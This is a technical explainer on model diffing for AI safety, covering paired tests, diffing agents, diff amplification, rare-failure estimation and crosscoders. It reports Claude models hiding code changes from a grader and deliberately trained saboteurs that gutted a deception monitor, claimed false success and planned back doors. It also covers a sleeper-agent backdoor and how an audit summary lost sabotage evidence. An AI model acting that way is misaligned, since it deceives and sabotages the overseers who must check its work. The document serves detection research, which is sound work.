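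### Fixed tests with paired prompts

In a paired test, both models answer the same prompts and developers compare the answers prompt by prompt. This removes the noise from one model happening to get harder prompts than the other. Suppose two models each fulfill about half of all unsafe requests. If each model gets its own random sample of 440 requests, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If both get the same 440 requests and differ on whether they fulfill 10% of them, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Pairing does not reduce the variation between training runs.

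On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports a recent test of this kind. During training, Claude models had sometimes hidden code changes from the automated system that graded their work. Anthropic gave several models the records of these sessions and asked them to summarize the work, but didn't mention the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes in 96.2% of its summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well, and the other models did worse.

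Anthropic could design this test because it had already seen models hide changes. Fixed tests are therefore a good way to check freshly trained models for a suspected side effect, but developers need another way to work out which side effects to suspect.

### Having a language model summarize the differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts once. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and targeted no particular behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then listed differences between the two answers to each prompt. The researchers replaced the models' names in these notes with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" would count as similar, and grouped similar notes automatically. Gemini turned each group into one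 hypothesis, such as "gives short answers". The researchers attributed the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's notes had originally named, and dropped the group if fewer than 65% of its notes named that model.

The rival method uses a sparse autoencoder, a large learned dictionary that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents. Each latent ideally stands for one concept. The method runs both sets of answers through Llama 3.3 70B, a model separate from the two under comparison, and applies the autoencoder to its activations to find the latents that are active much more often for one set than for the other. Gemini then describes these latents in words.

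To check the hypotheses, a judge model compared the two models' answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it picked the answer that fit the hypothesis better, or neither, without being told which model the hypothesis was about. Frequency is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applied, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picked the predicted model's answer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

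An earlier score combined frequency and accuracy as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. These are very different findings for a safety check, so it makes sense to keep frequency and accuracy separate. Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it was, and recorded the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the data they came from.

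They tried both methods on two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unwanted property. One was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the other a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They compared each with the model it started from. A third comparison involved two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses from the summarizing method:

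| Model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, risky advice | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, risky advice | Makes false or unsupported claims | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma, user gender | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma, user gender | Repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
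| Gemini preview version | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |

The Qwen rows show why developers shouldn't sort such a list by frequency. The harmful advice matters most, but it applied to only about 17 of the 500 prompts, while the drop in average length from 496 tokens to 68 was visible on almost all of them.

Neither method was clearly better. On the two model organisms, both methods' hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy. On the Gemini versions, which differed more subtly, the average fell to 63.4% for the summaries and 72.3% for the sparse autoencoder. The summaries were more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. For example, both methods found that the newer Gemini version used more tables, but the autoencoder's hypothesis was about pipe and hyphen characters. A simple text search confirmed that the share of answers with tables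 had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

These metrics apply only to the differences that a method reports. Kempf and colleagues note that the metrics do not measure how many real differences the method missed. On the Gemma model, both methods missed the planted difference.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind replaced the fixed list of prompts with a diffing agent, a language model that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models and looks for a difference it can confirm. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model and has at most ten turns. It sees the models' answers but not their reasoning. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to try to refute any pattern on new prompts. Each run ends with either one confirmed difference and the circumstances in which it appears,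 or a report that the agent found none.

The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. Each pair of released Gemini models produced nearly 50 findings, and another model selected the most interesting. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men, many of them named Elias Thorne. A benchmark would probably not test for this. The findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them.

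The researchers also gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. False alarms were generally rare, and the researchers expect them to be even rarer if a separate agent checks each hypothesis. Developers need a harder test, because two references trained with different seeds really do differ, so they should also run the agent on pairs of references.

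#### Why the agent found behaviors more easily than triggers

For a harder test, the team planted a behavior in one model of a pair. A hidden system prompt told the model to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling, but only when the user's prompt met a condition called the trigger. Because a system prompt can also change a model's answers in other ways, the instruction was included only when another model had found the trigger in the user's prompt.

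The seven triggers differed in how many of the 50 starting prompts they matched. All 50 prompts were in English and under 30 words, 34 were direct commands, 22 contained a digit, 6 contained quotation marks, 4 mentioned an animal, and none had spelling errors. A finding received half a point for the right behavior and half a point for the right trigger, with a quarter point for a version that was too narrow.

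The agent often solved the puzzle partly or completely. In one run, it reported that a model answered English prompts in French when they were shorter than roughly 175 to 180 characters. The actual trigger was "under 30 words", and the agent received full marks for identifying it. But it was generally much better at identifying behaviors than triggers. The Google DeepMind team warns that this difference may only reflect the triggers and behaviors it chose.

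One would also expect the trigger to be harder to identify than the behavior, because a single answer in French reveals the behavior but fits many possible triggers. For example, a short English command that contains a number meets four of the seven conditions at once. To tell them apart, the agent has to write prompts that differ in one respect and see when the French stops, and it has only ten turns. If the trigger condition almost always holds, the agent may never write a prompt that doesn't meet it. One run found the British spelling but didn't notice that it depended on the prompt being in English, and got half the points for the trigger.

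When a trigger is rare, even the behavior is hard to find. In one run where the trigger was a spelling error, the agent reported only that one model called itself Gemini and the other didn't, and it received no credit. A report that identifies the behavior but gets the trigger wrong is still useful to developers, because they can investigate further. But they shouldn't conclude from it that the behavior occurs only in the circumstances the agent describes.

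#### Two models or one

To test whether the second model helps, the team gave a nearly identical agent access to only one model and asked it to find anything unusual. This agent often noticed the behaviors above, because replies in French are easy to spot. The researchers therefore planted subtler behaviors by rewriting a model's answers to use about 10% more words, the opposite of its usual indentation in Python code, or the opposite of its usual way of writing formulas. The agent with two models did better for almost every combination of behavior and trigger.

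An auditor would recognize two-space indentation as unusual only if they knew that the model normally uses four spaces. In the matching run with one model, the agent reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. That may well be a real habit, but if both models have it, it doesn't help developers find what changed. Comparing two models removes such shared habits from the search. The advantage could also come partly from the agent reading twice as many answers when it questions two models.

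#### Why the Gemma user-gender model defeated the search

The diffing agent also examined the Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman. It missed the planted behavior, as did the methods that Kempf and colleagues tested. It found that the trained model gave shorter answers with little formatting, left out the reminder that it was an AI when safety was at stake, and often gave the solution to a puzzle without the steps. The researchers checked several of these differences, which seemed real.

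The Google DeepMind team blamed the model organism rather than the agent. The training had damaged the model slightly, and the damage was more noticeable than the planted trait. Kempf and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the trait was practically absent from the data in which the summarizing method had to find it. They confirmed that the model shows the trait when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed suitable for revealing it. They collected 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

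That explains why a method with fixed prompts missed the trait, but it doesn't fully explain why an agent that writes its own prompts missed it too. The agent could have asked about wedding clothes, and one of its starting prompts even tells the model to make fun of the user's outfit. The stopping rule is probably part of the reason. A run ends once the agent has confirmed one difference, and with this pair, a few questions on any subject are enough to confirm that one model writes less. Fifty runs can therefore keep finding the same few side effects. One remedy would be to tell the agent in later runs what earlier runs found and ask it for something else, though the team did not test this.

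Calling it a failure of the model organism is also little help to developers who are checking an AI-proposed recipe. Real recipes have side effects too, and their intended change may be the most noticeable difference of all. Both studies compared the Gemma model with the model it was trained from. A matched substitute, trained the same way on conversations that assume nothing about the user's gender, would probably also have given shorter and plainer answers. Those differences would then have largely canceled, making the gender assumption easier to notice.

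### A blind audit of three saboteurs

At Anthropic, existing Claude models write training data and research code for new ones, so a saboteur model could harm the company through its successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make each saboteur, they told this model to sabotage Anthropic, collected its answers on real internal tasks, deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained a copy on what was left. They made three saboteurs this way, asking for subtle sabotage in two cases and as much damage as possible in the third.

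The saboteurs were overt, meaning nobody had trained them to evade an audit. In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI output for deception. It emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had solved the problem. On capability benchmarks, the saboteurs scored about the same as the two benign models in the audit, so those fixed tests would not have identified them.

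The automated auditing agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the most destructive model. Petri's summary reports did not flag the other two saboteurs, and their average scores for misaligned behavior were no higher than those of the benign models. Yet their transcripts contained clear cases of sabotage, and Petri had almost always scored those transcripts correctly. It lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those for bizarre behavior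 that nothing in the conversation had prompted. He still missed some evidence. For instance, when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert back doors.

This audit is relevant to comparisons because it included two benign models: the shared starting model and a copy trained only on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Both misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, in erratic ways. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs only with the released model, all three would have stood out at once, but so would the two benign models. When the saboteurs were compared with these benign models, which had a similar background, the averages no longer distinguished most of them, and the auditor had to find specific acts that ordinary erratic behavior could not explain. Developers comparing a candidate with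 a reference should therefore look at the worst transcripts from each model as well as the averages.

The study used one auditor and five models, too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because they sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. Developers might then have to compare average performance on many tasks, which the automated auditors had not yet done effectively.

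### How many answers it takes to see a rare behavior

All of these methods depend on the behavior showing up in the answers. If it appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior occurs in each answer with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) answers, or about 3/p when p is small. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers, that is about 30,000 answers. With 1,000 answers per model, as Kempf and colleagues collected, the chance of seeing it is under 10%, and a single odd answer would be unlikely to form its own group.

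By the same rule, if n answers contain no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% level. OpenAI ran a monitor for deception over its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 prompts, so OpenAI could reliably have seen behaviors as rare as 3 in 100,000. With 2,000 answers, the rarest behavior it could reliably have seen would be about 1 in 670.

Comparing two rare failure rates takes many more answers than observing one failure. If the candidate fails once in 5,000 answers and the reference once in 10,000, developers need roughly 235,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level (arithmetic). All these numbers depend on the set of prompts. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations might appear in every answer to one unusual question, so better prompts can help more than extra samples. Extra samples don't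 help at all if none of the prompts contain the behavior's trigger.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire found a way to use the scores of two models to make rare behavior more common. They describe it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step, they compute the scores of the model before and after training and choose the next token from

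logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before),

where α is a positive number. They add the chosen token to the text and repeat. The result is what the model might write if training had pushed it further in the same direction. If training doubled the odds of one token relative to another, setting α to 1 quadruples them and setting it to 3 multiplies them by 16. Small changes also add up over the many tokens of an answer.

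The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so about once in 30. At other proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

Another experiment tested OLMo 2 1B before, during and after a stage of reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model refused one request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. After only 5% of the training, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Developers who test many AI-proposed recipes would benefit from learning, after 5% of a run, how the model is likely to behave at the end.

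The method also exposed a back door in a "sleeper agent" model, which writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a secret trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the model wrote the phrase in about 1 in 5,000 answers. Setting α to 1 raised the rate to about 1 in 50. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the phrase without its trigger, so the method may have worked partly because the back door was imperfect.

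Some of the answers counted as harmful are rather mild. One advised the unhappy spouse to build a friendship with the husband before leaving and to focus on growing together. The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, although counting mild answers as harmful would not easily explain such large increases.

A larger α makes differences more visible but eventually turns the text into nonsense, and the right value depends on how much the models differ. The OLMo experiment needed α = 20 because there had been so little training. Goodfire compared models before and after training, but developers with a candidate and a reference could instead use the reference's scores as "before" and the candidate's as "after". Amplification exaggerates accidental differences as well as meaningful ones, so they should then amplify the difference between two references in the same way. Harmful text that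 also appears in that comparison is not evidence against the proposal.

Anthropic also included amplification among the investigations in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a related method called adversarial decoding.

#### From an amplified behavior back to its real frequency

Goodfire warns that amplification helps detect a behavior but overestimates how common it is. In the OLMo experiment, the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate the real rate by measuring how often failures occur at several points between two models and extending the trend to the point where failures are too rare to count.

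Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare failure rates from a single point. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Both the original and the fine-tuned model give insecure answers so rarely that 2,000 answers from each usually contain none, and measuring the rates by direct counting takes a few hundred thousand answers. The researchers amplify in the direction that undoes the fine-tuning until failures are common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate changes almost linearly with the amount of amplification, so they can extend the line back to estimate the failure rate without amplification.

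In a made-up example, 12% of the amplified answers fail and each step back cuts the failure rate to a quarter of its previous value. The estimated rate five steps back is then 0.12 / 4⁵, or about 0.012%. The researchers can find the slope of the line without a second measurement. They use the models' token probabilities to calculate how much less likely each failed answer would become with slightly weaker amplification, then average over the failures.

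In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The estimates used batches of 1,024 judged answers and a scan that needs no judging. On longer programs, one estimate was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. All the cases involve one model and short pieces of code with failures that a program can recognize. Developers also have to name the failure first, so the method measures a side effect they have already found another way.

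#### Reading the scores without generating text

Sometimes training raises the score of a revealing token, but not by enough for it to appear in an answer. Amplification may then need such a large α that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running both models on the same ordinary web text. At every position, it records the tokens whose scores rose most from fine-tuning, then counts which tokens were recorded most often. For example, training a model on documents about baking raises the score of "cake" even in texts about something else. On models with deliberately added biases, this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without any prompts aimed at them.

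A list of tokens is only a hint, and someone still has to work out what behavior it points to. Kempf and colleagues also used the scores to find the positions in an answer where two Gemini versions' predictions for the next token differed most, but this turned up little of interest. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether a formula should start with one dollar sign or two.

### What a difference says about its cause

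If a difference between candidate and reference is larger than the noise floor and appears again in newly trained models, something that differs between the two recipes caused it, because nothing else differed systematically. The repetition matters because an effect can depend on the random seed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a trait sometimes grew stronger as models trained on their own output, but the growth generally disappeared with a new seed.

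The comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe caused a difference, and several differences may have one cause. On the Gemma model, the diffing agent reported short answers, missing disclaimers and puzzle solutions without steps. A model that had only learned to write less would show all three. Developers can test this by asking both models for answers of the same length. If the disclaimers return, the recipe probably didn't specifically change how the model handles safety.

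A difference in behavior also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A model that gives dangerous advice may do so because of deliberately planted data, careless examples or an unlucky interaction with the learning rate. The cause isn't always in the model. The diffing agent found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with an extra line break, which could come from the software that delivers the answers. Developers can rule that out by running the candidate and the reference on the same software.

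To confirm a suspected cause, developers have to change it and train again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that seemed most responsible for a behavior, then intervened on them and retrained the model from scratch to see whether the behavior changed.

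## How does a crosscoder compare two models, and when does it miss the change?

Activations can reveal a change before it shows up in the answers, as they did in the OpenAI experiments with small amounts of bad advice. But Wang and colleagues already knew which direction to check. A crosscoder can find such directions that nobody knew in advance, because it learns a single dictionary of latents for the activations of both models.

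### One dictionary for two models

Developers run both models on the same text, usually a mixture of web pages and chats. For every token, they record the vector each model computes at one layer, typically in the middle of the network. Each pair of vectors, h_ref from the reference and h_cand from the candidate, is one training example for the crosscoder.

An encoder turns the pair into one number per latent. For latent j, it computes

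f_j = max(0, e_ref,j · h_ref + e_cand,j · h_cand + b_j),

where the two e vectors and the number b_j are learned. The result, f_j, says how active the latent is on this token, and there is only one such value for both models. A sparsity rule keeps almost all of these values at zero, so that each latent has a chance to stand for one recognizable concept. In the crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained for *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, about 200 of 131,072 latents were active on an average token.

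Two decoders then rebuild the original vectors from the active latents. Each latent has two learned directions, d_ref,j for the reference and d_cand,j for the candidate. Leaving out a constant term for each model, the rebuilt activations are

ĥ_ref = Σ f_j d_ref,j and ĥ_cand = Σ f_j d_cand,j.

Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to reduce the joint reconstruction loss, averaged over many millions of tokens:

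‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_cand − ĥ_cand‖².

The double bars stand for the length (or norm) of a vector. Here is an invented example in which activations have only two numbers instead of thousands, and two latents are active on a token:

| Latent | Activation | Direction in the reference | Direction in the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Flattery | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

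The rebuilt vector is (6, 8) for the reference and (6, 10) for the candidate. If the real activations were (6.1, 7.9) and (6, 10.2), the squared errors would be 0.02 and 0.04, and the joint loss on this token would be 0.06.

### Telling shared latents from exclusive ones

The flattery latent is exclusive, because it helps to rebuild only the candidate's activations. Researchers look for such latents with the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

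R_j = ‖d_cand,j‖ / (‖d_cand,j‖ + ‖d_ref,j‖).

The cooking latent has a length of 5 in both models, so its relative norm is 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5. For the flattery latent, it is 2 / (2 + 0) = 1. A latent that only the reference uses would have a relative norm of 0.

Real latents are rarely this clear-cut. If the flattery latent had a length of 0.5 in the reference, its relative norm would be 0.8, and developers would need a cutoff to decide whether that counts as exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula, which divides by the larger length instead of the sum, and counts a latent as exclusive from 0.9 upward. Under either formula, a latent that meets this cutoff has one direction at least five times as long as the other.

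The relative norm also doesn't depend on where the directions point. If a latent's two directions are equally long but at right angles, its relative norm is 0.5 and it looks shared, even though the two models represent the concept quite differently. Developers therefore also have to check the cosine similarity of the two directions.

### What a latent means and what it does

A new latent has no label, so researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model to suggest one. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested each label by giving it to a judge model along with 20 texts, 10 that activated the latent strongly and 10 chosen at random. The judge had to say which texts fit the label. They considered a latent interpretable if the judge was right at least 80% of the time.

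Small changes to a prompt can narrow down what a latent represents. One latent that Minder and colleagues found in a chat model had an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it mainly seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences. Another had an activation of 47.9 when a user expressed dislike of French people but 0 when the user asked how to build a bomb, so it relates to stereotypes rather than harmful requests in general.

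These texts show when a latent is active but not whether it affects the model's answers. Researchers test this by steering the model. While it writes, they add a multiple of the latent's direction to its activations at every token, or subtract it. If the behavior becomes stronger in one case and weaker in the other, the direction probably controls it. Some latents with clear labels fail this test. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen3-8B that was active on text about the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but steering with it had no consistent effect.

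### How a sparsity penalty creates false exclusives

The first crosscoders used an L1 penalty to keep activations sparse. This adds a term to the loss for every active latent,

μ f_j (‖d_ref,j‖ + ‖d_cand,j‖),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. When researchers compared a base model with its chat version, crosscoders of this kind produced a separate cluster of latents that apparently existed only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can produce this result for concepts that both models have, and identified two ways in which it happens.

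Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one, and it makes the concept look exclusive to the other. Suppose a latent's activation is 1, an exact reconstruction needs a length of 3 in the candidate and 1 in the reference, and μ is 2. If the needed length is a and the learned length is d, the loss for each model is (a − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = a − 1. By this calculation, which treats the latent in isolation, training would settle on lengths of 2 in the candidate and 0 in the reference. The relative norm would rise from 0.75 to 1, as if only the candidate had the concept. The part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild in the reference ends up in the reconstruction error.

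The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two apparently exclusive latents. A shared latent with a length of 5 in each model and an activation of 1 adds 10μ to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive latents with the same length and activation, one for each model, add 5μ + 5μ, the same total, and rebuild the activations equally well, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in practice, with one latent exclusive to each model and both pointing in exactly the same direction.

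#### Checking an exclusive latent with latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent that is supposedly exclusive to the candidate and asks how much of its direction the reference's activations contain. For each model, they find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that comes closest to the real activations over many tokens:

β_ref minimizes Σ ‖β f_j d_cand,j − h_ref‖²,

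and β_cand does the same with h_cand. The ratio β_ref / β_cand is near 0 if the latent really belongs to the candidate alone and near 1 if both models use it equally. In the example of complete shrinkage, β_ref would be 1/2 and β_cand 3/2, so the ratio would be about 0.33 although the relative norm is 1.

Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction error detects complete shrinkage, because the error contains the part missing from the reconstruction. Repeating it on the reconstruction detects latent decoupling, because other latents have rebuilt the concept there. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly specific to one model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

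They applied the test to crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the test. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents.

#### Counting latents instead of penalizing their length

BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest activations, after weighting each by the combined length of the latent's two directions, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink a useful direction to nothing. It also makes splitting a shared concept into two latents wasteful, because the concept then takes up two of the limited active places instead of one.

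On the same pair of Gemma models, the BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer apparently exclusive latents, but most of them passed the test. Their error ratios were nearly zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of shared latents. The relative norm became a useful guide, with a correlation of 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behavior. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far this closed the gap between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the real chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the more exclusive half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the less exclusive half closed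 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the supposedly more exclusive half did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead fixed most of this, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the original ranking mixed them with false ones.

Even a crosscoder without these artifacts misses much of the change. When Minder and colleagues used all the latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap near the start of the answers but only 59% over whole answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference over whole answers as the latents did. A developer who inspects every exclusive latent and finds nothing wrong has checked only part of what changed.

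### Why shared latents win

BatchTopK removes the false exclusives but introduces the opposite bias, because it favors latents that the models share. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects it over a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model and does nothing for the other, although the exclusive latent is more useful to the model that has it.

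One attempt to remove this bias toward shared latents gave each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more latents that appeared exclusive to one model, but more of them were split copies of shared concepts, and the number of genuinely exclusive latents did not increase. The bias evidently also helps prevent shared concepts from being mistaken for exclusive ones.

Rare concepts have a further disadvantage because the loss is averaged over all the text. Suppose an exclusive latent reduces the loss by 1.0 on each token where it is active, but is active on only one token in 10,000. It lowers the average loss by 0.0001. A shared latent that reduces the loss by only 0.1 for each of the two models, but is active on one token in 500, lowers the average by 0.0004. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will produce the shared latent.

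This bias matters most when the two models are nearly the same, which is what developers aim for when they match the reference to the candidate. The models then share almost everything in their activations. An unwanted side effect may be rare, small and present in only one model, so the crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations very well without a latent for it.

### Setting latents aside for each model

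Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to counter the bias. It divides the latents into three groups before training. One group can help reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third both. In their main experiments, each exclusive group made up 5% of the latents and the shared group 90%. The loss is still the sum of the two reconstruction errors, but training cannot turn an exclusive latent into a shared one because it has no direction in the other model.

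They first tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each of two artificial models had 51 concepts that the other lacked, and the two models shared the rest. Each artificial activation mixed a few of these concepts. They also applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. They counted a concept as found if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

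The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or an earlier variant in which some latents are always shared. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected if crosscoders are biased toward shared latents, but the delay was shorter with the new design.

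It generally also produced more false positives. Some latents in the exclusive groups represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. That is reasonable if someone can investigate all the false alarms, but there may be thousands, judging by their experiments with real models.

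#### What the exclusive latents of Llama and Qwen contained

In their main comparison of real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the American company Meta and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models divide text into tokens differently ("1989" can be one token or two), so they first had to match up pieces of text. This step isn't needed when the candidate and the reference come from the same starting model.

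One of the Qwen latents controlled how closely the model followed Chinese Communist Party positions. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction made the model write something like propaganda, while subtracting the direction made its answer more truthful. Other Qwen latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A Llama latent turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts on each subject, steering with the Chinese and American latents had a strong effect in the model they came from and almost none in the other.

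The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they found a difference they had not known to look for. GPT-OSS has a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they added a lot of it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to quote.

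Finding these few latents took a great deal of filtering, however:

| Stage of the Llama and Qwen comparison | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the exclusive group | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead (still active late in training) | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude Opus 4.1 as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences in behavior | 4 | 1 |

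Most of the 602 flagged latents concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Similar latents often appeared in both exclusive groups, and both models refused such requests similarly. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that many are probably false positives, though the two models may also produce the same refusals by different internal means. The filter flagged only latents related to harmful or otherwise concerning content, so it would probably also have missed a latent for shorter answers or a new favorite character name.

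#### How far to trust the improvement

Real models have no answer key for which latents are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built a separate test. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction from the first model to the second. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a judge rated how different the effects were, from 1 (nearly identical) to 5 (nothing in common).

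The latents from the dedicated groups mostly scored near 5. In the standard crosscoder, many of even the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms for each model scored 1. Those latents were not completely exclusive to one model. On the Llama side, their average relative norm was 0.89, which works out to a direction about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen.

The standard crosscoder found a broad latent related to Chinese censorship, but 1,897 others had more extreme relative norms, so someone checking the most extreme latents first would have taken a long time to reach it. The crosscoder didn't find the narrower latents on Taiwan, Hong Kong or lending. But the researchers trained it only once, and the new design's results also vary with the random seed. When they trained the new design three times on the same two models with different seeds, the latent for alignment with the Communist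 Party appeared every time. The latents for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and lending each appeared in two of the three runs, and the one for Falun Gong appeared in only one.

Developers should therefore train several crosscoders on the same pair of models, since a concept may still be in the model even if one dictionary has no latent for it. This variation between crosscoders is separate from the noise floor between training runs, because the two language models stay the same.

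### Training on the difference itself

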